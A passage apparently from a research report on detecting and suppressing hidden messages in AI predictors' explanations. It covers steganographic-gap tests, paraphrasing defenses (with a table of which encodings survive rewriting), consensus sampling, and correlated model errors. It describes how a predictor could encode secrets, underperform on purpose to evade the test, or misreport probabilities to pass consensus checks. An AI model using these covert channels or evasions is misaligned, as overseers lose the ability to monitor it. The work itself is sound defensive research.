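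A code that anyone can read produces no gap in accuracy between the predictors. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The original model, without this training, predicted the loan decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model did (88%). A tester would therefore need another method to detect open bias like this.

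### Using the gap on a predictor

As before, a second copy of the predictor being checked can serve as the receiver and a reference predictor as the comparison model. The tester could assign Oslo or Lima by coin toss, remove any mention of the city from the explanations, and ask both models to guess it. If the copy were right 55% of the time and the reference 50%, the tester would need about 1,240 explanations to detect the difference with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. This assumes the two models' guesses are independent.

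That calculation assumes that a copy of the predictor can read the message. If the message is for a person with a key, or for a model that nobody has thought to test, a copy may gain nothing from the text. A copy that can read the message might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reply that it would have to lower its score to exactly the comparison model's level, which is difficult if it doesn't know which model that is.

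The comparison model also has to be as capable as the receiver. In one calculation, the text is a noisy measurement with no code in it. A reader who knows how to use the measurement is right 69% of the time, while one who always gives the same answer is right 50%. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability.

Something similar happened in another of their loan experiments, where the case of the headings encoded the applicant's nationality. The comparison model was right only 48% of the time, largely because its training summaries were shorter and in a different style. When they had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. Trying several comparison models, and helping each interpret the text, would reduce false alarms of this kind.

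Choosing the task is the hardest part, because the hidden content has to matter for it. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some message produces no gap on any of them but produces one on another task. A message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. For example, it might state only whether the right answer, yes or no, matches a coin toss that the receiver will see next week. The receiver can't learn anything about the answer from the message until it sees the toss, and then it can work out the answer. A longer list of tasks leaves fewer messages that can go undetected, so it makes sense to start with tasks that would expose the most harmful messages, such as those about whether the predictor is being tested.

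### Restating an explanation in another model's words

The operators can try to destroy a hidden message, rather than look for it, by having another model rewrite the explanation. Anwar and colleagues tested this on six codes for an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. They trained a model to write and read each code, then compared how often it predicted the right decision from the original summary and from two rewrites. One prompt asked the rewriter to keep all details, and the other told it to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. A reader with no clue to nationality could be right about 70% of the time.

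| What carried the code | Original | Careful rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

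The careful rewrite removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive rewrite disrupted all four that depended on format or wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the careful one. In one case, it changed $18,742 in annual expenses to $18,742 a month. Neither rewrite had much effect on the two codes that were part of the meaning, which a faithful rewrite has to preserve.

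Paraphrasing is hard to use as a test for hidden encodings because each result has more than one explanation. For example, Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for encoded reasoning by training an earlier version of the model on its original reasoning and on a paraphrased copy, then comparing the results. If both perform equally well, there may be no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the paraphrased copy works less well, the paraphrasing may have removed a code or just damaged the reasoning.

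Training the rewriter for the job can help. In the coin-flip experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for rewriting the text in ways that shrank the steganographic gap without changing the receiver's answers. The trained model nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the hidden content readable to the comparison model. But the training needed a known receiver and a known task, so it has the same weaknesses as the gap itself.

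If a predictor explains itself in separate claims, a simpler option is to have a reference predictor write the explanation from the list of claims, without access to the original wording. This removes any message that depended on wording or format. The reference must be free of the hidden code, and someone should check that it hasn't changed any numbers. Messages carried by the meaning of the claims would remain, but scoring the claims may catch some of them. For example, if the checked predictor treats the same degree as a strength for English applicants and a weakness for Welsh ones, honest references should disagree with at least one of those claims, and the residuals will depend on nationality.

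## Answering only where several models agree

The tests so far try to establish whether a predictor is hiding messages. *Consensus sampling*, which Kalai and colleagues first posted in November 2025, uses a similar comparison between models to limit how much information a hidden message can carry. It releases an output only if several models give it similar probability, and otherwise abstains, so nobody has to work out which model is hiding something.

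### One round with three models

The method needs k models. Each must be able to produce a random output and give the probability it assigns to any output another model produces. The operator sets s, the number of models they are willing to assume are safe (without knowing which), and R, the maximum number of attempts.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Get the probability of that output under all k models.
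3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Release the output with a probability equal to that ratio, which is never more than 1.
5. If the output isn't released, start again. After R failures, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and a forecast has three possible explanations. Model A has a hidden code, and the third explanation carries its message.

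| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 81% |
| Explanation 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 77% |
| Explanation 3 (coded) | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 12% |

If the round picks model A and A proposes explanation 3, the proposal is accepted only 12% of the time, because the other two models give that text very little probability. If model B proposes explanation 1, it is accepted 81% of the time. Real texts have far smaller probabilities than these, but the acceptance rate depends only on their ratios.

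Overall, one round has a 3% chance of releasing the coded explanation, compared with 25% if the operator used a random model. The column for the two smallest probabilities adds up to 0.62, which is the chance that a round releases anything. The method therefore abstains 38% of the time with one attempt and 2% with four.

### Limits on risk, leakage and abstention

The chance that a round draws an output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the ratio leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't exceed the average over any s models, including the safe ones. Adding this up over all harmful outputs and all R attempts gives the guarantee on risk:

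probability of a harmful output ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models),

where a model's risk is its own probability of producing a harmful output on that question. For R = 4, the bound in the example is 12%, and the true figure is 4.7%.

The guarantee holds for any set of harmful outputs, so nobody has to define the set. For a hidden message, the set could be all the texts the receiver would decode as a particular 20-bit secret. An honest model writes such a text by accident about one time in a million, so with four attempts the method releases one at most about four times in a million. The guarantee is much weaker when the safe models often fail. In a 2025 talk, Kalai gave the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers perhaps 5% of the time, where multiplying the risk by ten leaves little protection.

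The second guarantee limits *leakage*, the information that the unsafe models can add to an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models have the same effect as if they chose one, or none, of R candidate outputs drawn from the safe models alone. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so an answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 1 bit for R = 1, 2.3 bits for R = 4 and about 10 bits for R = 1,000.

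How often the method abstains depends on the *overlap* between the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to each output. The overlap ranges from 0, for models that never produce the same output, to 1, for identical models. For models B and C it is 0.50 + 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.90. With three models of which two are safe, each round succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap. If the overlap is 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is therefore at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds and 1% for 44. Allowing 44 rounds raises the leakage limit to 5.5 bits.

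Kalai and colleagues also prove that this trade-off is the best possible. Given the same models, any rule that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk.

The method developed from a simpler idea, the *pointwise median*, which weights each output by the median of the probabilities the models give it. In the example, the medians are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.04, so the coded explanation gets 4% of the total, however much probability model A gives it. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from this distribution in general, and it protects users only if most of the models are safe. Consensus sampling's risk guarantee holds even if only one model is safe, although an unsafe model can then make the method abstain every time.

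### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit by a fair coin toss, and the other used a coin that came up 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret message. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5.

The method suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, as the theory predicts. A random string matches a one-bit secret half the time, so releasing a match reveals almost nothing. A random string matches a 16-bit secret only once in 65,536 times. More attempts reduced abstention. For long messages, the formulas give an abstention rate of about 56% with one attempt and 6% with five.

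The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens, and 30 short prompts. The unsafe source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 test images. Picking a source at random would release a message-carrying image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in any of its runs:

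| Maximum attempts (R) | Abstention, observed | Abstention, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of message-carrying images could still be as high as 12%. Abstentions also fell to zero partly by luck, since the formula predicts about two in 30 prompts.

Kalai and colleagues call this experiment a sanity check because they kept the unsafe source simple. For a given prompt and key, it always produced the same image, to which the ordinary model assigned almost no probability. A careful sender would stay much closer to the ordinary model's distribution. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works as designed, but not how often it would abstain with independently trained models.

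### A method from copyright protection

Consensus sampling builds on a method for stopping models from reproducing copyrighted text, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) describe in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They note that a model trained without a certain poem is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, so they split the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities.

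Suppose each of two models recites its own memorised poem half the time and otherwise writes the same new text as the other. Each poem has a probability of 0.5 under one model and almost zero under the other, so the combined model almost always writes the new text. Consensus sampling with s = 1 uses the same rule to suppress hidden messages instead of poems. The copyright setting is easier because neither model's outputs are chosen to defeat the rule.

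Vyas and colleagues also measured the overlap between two language models with 350 million parameters each, trained on separate parts of a collection of web text. Their figures imply an overlap of about 85% on a typical token, and about 70% for a pair with 125 million parameters each.

These overlaps shrink quickly as a text gets longer. Multiplying 85% by itself 100 times gives about one in eleven million. This estimate is too low, because a model that gives one token less probability than the other model may give the next token more. A second measure from the same experiment suggests a rough upper limit of 2% for 100 tokens and two in a billion for 500. At that rate, releasing one 500-token explanation would take hundreds of millions of attempts.

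There are two reasons to expect more overlap. The larger pair overlapped more than the smaller pair, and frontier models might overlap more still. Kalai and colleagues also note that a good model adapts to what it has already written. If the first half of a text follows one punctuation style, both models will probably continue in that style, even if one would otherwise prefer another.

When overlap is very low, one suggested option is to multiply every acceptance ratio by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer but allows L more bits of leakage per answer. For the Pythia models, where changing only the seed made a difference of about 100 bits over an average passage, L would have to be about 100, so the guarantee would allow a hidden message of about 12 characters in each passage.

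### Checking one token at a time

Another way to avoid constant abstention is to combine the models at every token instead of judging whole texts. Vyas and colleagues tried this, but Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* that a rule based only on the next token can repeatedly favour the same model, until that model has reproduced a long memorised passage.

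Their method, CP-Fuse, also tracks how likely the text so far is under each model. If the text is likelier under one model, the method gives more weight to the other, so that on average the text becomes about equally likely under both. If no mixture can achieve that, it takes the next token from the other model alone. Abad and colleagues tested CP-Fuse on pairs of models trained to memorise separate sets of text or code, and it cut copying by a factor of more than 25. A similar rule might disrupt a code that makes a text much likelier under one model, but CP-Fuse has no limit on leakage like the one for consensus sampling.

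In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) compared whole-text consensus sampling with token-by-token rules, using language models fine-tuned on flawed data. In one test, they trained one model to begin its responses with "Eagle:" and another with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because each model almost always began with a word that the other almost never used. A rule that took the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token produced an answer to every request, and none of the answers contained either prefix.

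In another test, one to three of the four models had learned to give bad medical advice. With s = 1, consensus sampling answered one or two of 80 medical requests, because any single model could effectively block an answer. With s = 3 and one bad model, it answered 78, and one of those answers was bad. All four models started from the same pretrained network, and the three good ones differed only in their random seed, so independently trained models would probably agree less often.

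Token-by-token rules depend just as heavily on the number of good models. One such rule, which uses the third-largest of the four models' probabilities, gave 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three bad models, respectively. The most protective rule kept only the changes from the original network that all four fine-tuned models shared, and it gave three or four bad answers even with three bad models. This rule can't be used with predictors trained separately from scratch, because they have no common original network.

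The test that comes closest to an encoding used hidden preferences. Narang and colleagues gave one model a preference for pandas and another a preference for eagles by training them on number sequences that never mentioned either animal. Consensus sampling rarely abstained, but it let through more of the preferences than the rule based on shared changes. This is probably because naming a favourite animal takes only a word or two, and a mild preference still leaves a large overlap between the models.

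Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) also object to frequent abstention. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a variant that always answers. After R failures, it returns to the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. With three models and s = 2, it releases the one with the highest probability under any single model. This seems a poor defense against hidden messages. If honest models rarely overlap, most questions will reach this last step, which favors coded text because the model that wrote it gives it a high probability.

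### Getting the true probabilities

Consensus sampling works only if each model's reported probabilities match the ones it actually uses to choose its outputs. In the three-model example, model A gives its coded explanation a probability of 0.70. If it falsely reported 0.03, close to the other models' figures, the ratio would rise from 12% to 83%.

A hidden code can cause the same problem without an obvious lie. In the image experiment, the unsafe source used a secret key to choose among ordinary-looking images. The chosen image has probability one for someone with the key. Its probability averaged over all possible keys is the same as under the ordinary model. A source that reported that average would pass the comparison while still sending its message.

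Operators can prevent this by running the models themselves and using their own random numbers to pick each token from the probabilities the network computes. Any hidden code then has to change those probabilities, and comparison with the other models can expose it. Operators can't do this when an outside company supplies finished texts and its own probability figures. Many companies also report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. When Narang and colleagues used such lists, two models' lists often had no token in common, and the rule based on the smaller probability frequently abstained.

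The guarantees also cover only one answer at a time. With R = 4, a thousand answers could leak up to 2,300 bits, or about 290 characters. The copyright method has a similar gap. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) analyzes the earlier definition and finds that protection on a single prompt doesn't guarantee any protection over many prompts.

Enough of the models must also be safe, and Kalai and colleagues offer no way to train or recognise safe models. If more than k − s models share the same encoding, the guarantees no longer limit it.

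### Why yes-or-no predictions suit the method

Predictors overlap much more when their answers are short. Suppose two honest predictors estimate the probability of an event at 0.68 and 0.72, and each answers "yes" or "no" at random with those probabilities. Their answer distributions have an overlap of 0.68 + 0.28 = 0.96, but would have almost none if the predictors wrote long explanations of the same forecasts.

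The method is best suited to decisions such as whether the Scaffold in Scientist AI should release an answer. Suppose three predictors each output "release" or "withhold", and s is 2. If only one outputs "release", the two smallest probabilities of "release" are both zero, so the system never releases the answer. If two output "release", each attempt succeeds half the time, and the system abstains only 6% of the time after four attempts. This is a majority vote with occasional abstentions, so one corrupted predictor can decide the outcome only when the other two disagree.

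The protection here comes from the short answer and the vote. The leakage guarantee adds little, because an answer of "yes", "no" or an abstention can carry at most 1.58 bits, which is already the guarantee's limit at R = 2.

Probabilities are harder to handle than decisions. If one predictor always reports 0.70 for a question and another always reports 0.71, the method treats them as disagreeing completely, because neither ever gives the other's answer. If honest answers near 0.70 have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, two predictors will report the same hundredth only about 7% of the time. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 raises this to about 32%.

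An operator could instead publish the median of the predictors' probabilities, which always gives an answer. This blocks large shifts but not small ones. If the reference predictors give 0.68 and 0.72, the checked predictor can answer 0.69 or 0.71 to send a bit, and either answer will be the median. Three equally accurate predictors will each supply the median on about a third of questions, so many of the hidden bits would reach the published answers. Rounding the median to the nearest 0.05 would turn both 0.69 and 0.71 into 0.70.

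Requiring agreement also discards the answers of better-informed models. In the bag-of-balls example, a predictor that has seen both draws answers 0.84, but if two references have seen only the first, the median is 0.70. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone model that appears to be a genius could also be the malicious one. Giving the references the missing evidence first would reduce the loss.

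## Shared training data and correlated errors

Most of the calculations so far assume that honest predictors make mistakes independently, but predictors trained on much of the same text probably don't. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several models make together more often than they would if their errors were independent. They make an encoding in a single predictor easier to find, because errors common to all the models cancel in the residual, but they also make agreement between predictors less reassuring.

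### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem decades ago in *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of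 a thoroughly tested 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. At those failure rates, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision their programs used. About half of all faults appeared in more than one program.

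Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The AI systems wrote 48 programs in three programming languages from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

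Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30%.

### Why separate work isn't enough

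Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams that never communicate can fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible teams whose program would fail on it. Two teams picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

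The first term is the value we would expect if the failures were independent, and the second is never negative. The failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin comes up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails 26% of the time, not 25%. This happens because the coins share the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

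The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In another example, a typical program fails on one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than 10% of the teams' programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because they are correlated, it takes 17 versions to reach that failure rate. On an input where more than half of all teams' programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

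The same reasoning applies to predictors. Training them separately stops one model from copying another, but some questions will still be hard for all of them, for instance because the available text on a subject is sparse or misleading.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses existing results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong.

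| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than random errors would.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues treated a human rating as the truth for each of 450 résumé–job pairs and correlated the models' errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating pushes every model's error in the same direction.

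A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A tester who used both would effectively have only one independent reference.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company adds only two percentage points. One fairly harmless explanation is that the questions strong models still miss tend to have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

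Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Plain agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

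Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same quantity for two independent models with the same average probabilities on the right answers and the rest spread evenly over the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.80 on four-option questions. Expected agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of zero would mean that the models agree no more than independent ones.

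CAPA can't replace the baseline disagreement that the check needs. If two identical predictors assigned a probability of exactly 0.70 to the right answer on every yes-or-no question, their observed and expected agreement would both be 0.58, so their CAPA would be zero. But the gap between their forecasts, which the check uses to find an encoding, would be zero too.

Goel and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. If reference predictors score the claims in an explanation, the ones most similar to the predictor being checked may inflate the scores the most.

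### Shared beliefs or shared habits

Models might make the same mistake because they learned the same falsehood or because they share a quirk in how they answer.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as chance would produce. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed. Both results were statistically significant, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7, six out of 12, was not (p = 0.07). Ding's estimate of chance allowed for each model's preference for certain answer letters. Some of the shared errors may be correct answers that the answer key wrongly marks as incorrect.

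Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that models' preferences for certain answer letters can look a lot like shared ignorance. Ali gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time, and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. After allowing for overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letter of the right answer rather than the question's content. It depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, only a marginal pattern remained. Later analysis linked that pattern to two pairs of near-duplicate models and again to Llama-3.2-1B.

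These results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues. Ali's analysis allows for some questions being harder for every model, which is the source of correlation in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. It also records only whether each answer was right, so it can't show whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

Ali's method suggests a precaution for yes-or-no forecasts, where a tendency to say "yes" is the equivalent of a favourite letter. In the forecasting data from Spiro, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. To cancel a constant preference for "yes", a tester could ask each question in both forms, "Will it happen?" and "Will it fail to happen?", reverse the sign of the second log-odds and average the two.

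Ali also found that one model's answers to unrelated questions became correlated when every question in a run used the same random seed for sampling. Operators who fix the seed so that others can rerun a forecast should therefore use a different seed for each question.

### Correlation in estimates and forecasts

Multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, but the residual depends on how far off an answer is. The closest measurements come from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They had 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, estimate 529 quantities, and measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models.

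They convert these correlations into an effective number of independent answers. For N answers with correlation ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty from the same model are worth 1.1.

On any given question, repeated answers from one model varied independently. The correlation came from the model's average error on each question, much as in the coin example. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the correlation between models. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than others.

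They also let teams whose members were all the same model see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the members' shared error was almost unchanged. This is a good reason to keep predictors from communicating during the check, because communication can make them agree on a wrong answer.

For forecasts of real events, ρ is much harder to measure. Spiro's error correlations include the randomness of the outcome, which affects every model alike. Even if two predictors missed a correct probability of 0.70 by independent errors of 0.2 in log-odds, their errors measured against the outcome would have a correlation of 0.99. The check depends on the correlation between errors relative to the correct probability, which nobody knows.

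Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting gave probabilities further from these three but were about as accurate. Removing Grok 4 from the best five-forecast combination lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight gets 100, while removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample is small and the figures have no confidence intervals.

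Models other than language models can also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the COVID-19 models research groups submitted to a US forecasting hub had highly correlated errors, which limited the benefit of averaging their forecasts.

### What correlation does to the residual

A simple way to represent correlated errors is to split each predictor's error into a part that all the predictors share and a part specific to that predictor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a version of this for language models. If each predictor's error in log-odds has variance σ², and any two predictors' errors have correlation ρ, then the shared part has variance ρσ² and each specific part has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

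The residual subtracts the average of K references from the checked predictor's answer. Both contain the same shared part, so it cancels. What remains is the checked predictor's own error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and the average of the references' own errors, with variance (1 − ρ)σ²/K. The residual's variance is therefore

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/K).

In the earlier example, σ was 0.2, there were four references, and the encoding shifted each answer by 0.05, which added 0.0025 to the variance. With uncorrelated errors, the tester needed about 4,950 questions.

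| Correlation ρ | Residual variance without encoding | Increase from encoding | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 5% | 4,950 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 7% | 2,420 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 12.5% | 790 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 25% | 200 |

The number of questions needed for detection is proportional to (1 − ρ)². A correlation of 0.6, close to what Fortuna and Bertalanič measured between different models, reduces that number by a factor of six. The checked predictor can also send less before it is likely to be caught. A receiver estimating the honest answers from four references would get about 67 bits from 790 answers, compared with 170 bits from 4,950 answers at zero correlation.

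This saving applies only if 0.2 is each model's total error. If a tester compares honest models and finds a spread of 0.2 among them, that spread already excludes the shared error, and the tester still needs 4,950 questions. The spread of about 0.2 in the World Cup forecasts, for example, was estimated from the gaps between models, so correlation can't reduce the number of questions there. Testers need only the spread, so they don't have to measure ρ.

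The cancellation also removes an encoding that all the models share, however many questions the tester asks.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose five predictors with σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6 answer a question. Their answers will typically have a spread of about 0.13 in log-odds. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would divide this by √5 and conclude that the average is accurate to about 0.06. The average's true standard error is 0.165, almost three times as large. Even an unlimited number of such predictors would only reduce it to 0.155.

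Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even more misleading. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

In the 1980s, some engineers proposed to save on testing by running two versions of a program and accepting any output on which they agreed. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this would let through every fault the versions had in common. On the Airbus A310, by contrast, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. That works even when the programs share faults, because the system uses disagreement to detect trouble and doesn't rely on agreement to prove that the outputs are safe.

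The proposed check is sound only as a test for differences between the checked predictor and its references. A residual well outside the baseline shows that the checked predictor differs from them, but doesn't identify the cause. If the residual is small, the predictors are alike, but they could all be wrong or all carry the same encoding.

### Making the references more independent

A tester can reduce the risk of a shared encoding by choosing reference predictors that have less in common with the predictor being checked, but any such choice also makes honest predictors disagree more.

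Changing only the random seed gives the narrowest baseline, but the resulting predictors will probably share mistakes that come from the data or the training method.

Training the reference predictors on separate data prevents any single document from influencing more than one of them. But each predictor then sees less data, so their honest answers will differ wherever only one of them had the relevant facts. Splitting one collection of web pages in half also leaves some overlap in content, because the same claims appear on many sites.

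Using a different architecture reduces correlated errors somewhat. In the HuggingFace data, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about eight percentage points more often than models with different ones, after controlling for company, accuracy and other features. Nogueira and colleagues found that, for the coding models they tested, switching models reduced shared errors much more than switching programming languages.

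Switching to a predictor from another developer changes the most things at once. But sharing a company added only seven points to the agreement on HuggingFace and two on Helm, and programs from the two universities in the missile experiment had the same faults. Most developers train on large parts of the same public internet. Predictors from different developers can also disagree often for honest reasons, as they did on Spiro's questions. A tester who switches developers may therefore get a much wider baseline of honest disagreement while many of the errors stay correlated.

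Suppose more varied references lower ρ from 0.8 to 0.4 and leave each model's accuracy unchanged. By the formula, the average of all five predictors then has an error of 0.14 in log-odds instead of 0.18, but the tester needs about 1,780 questions to find the encoding instead of 200. Aitchison and colleagues value Grok 4 because it differs from the other models, but that difference would also make it a poor reference for detecting shifts of a hundredth.

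It seems best to compare the predictor with both kinds of reference and keep the results separate. References that differ from it only in their seed can reveal small deviations peculiar to one training run, while references from other developers can reveal larger deviations that come from its own developer's data or methods.

False alarms can occur when the references' errors correlate more strongly with each other than with the checked predictor's errors. Suppose all four references come from one developer and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but the checked predictor comes from another developer and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with theirs. A baseline built from the references predicts a residual variance of 0.010. An honest checked predictor would have a residual variance of 0.026, and the variance test would probably flag it within about 15 questions. The tester should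 check how closely the references agree with each other, and the case of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 suggests not relying on the developers' names.

### Patterns that every model learns

A common objection to ensembles is that training several networks doesn't help when they all learn the same false pattern. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish two types of tank, using photos that show the first type only at night and the second only by day. The network may learn to recognise darkness. Four more networks trained on the same photos with different seeds will probably do the same, and all five will confidently mislabel a tank of the second type photographed at night.

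Supporters of Bayesian designs like Scientist AI hope to do better by giving weight to every explanation that fits the data. "This type of tank" and "darkness" fit the photos equally well, so a good posterior should be uncertain about a night photo of the tank type that appeared only in daytime photos. Critics reply that the result depends on the prior, and that if the prior favours the same simple patterns as ordinary neural networks, the exact posterior will behave much like a very large ensemble and be just as confident. The two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone can find a better prior, and comparing predictors that share a prior can't settle that.

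A false pattern that all the predictors share cancels in the residual, so the check neither raises a false alarm nor detects the pattern. For example, if every model has learned to give slightly higher probabilities when the person asking lives in Oslo, the residuals won't depend on the city, even though each model's answers carry information about it.

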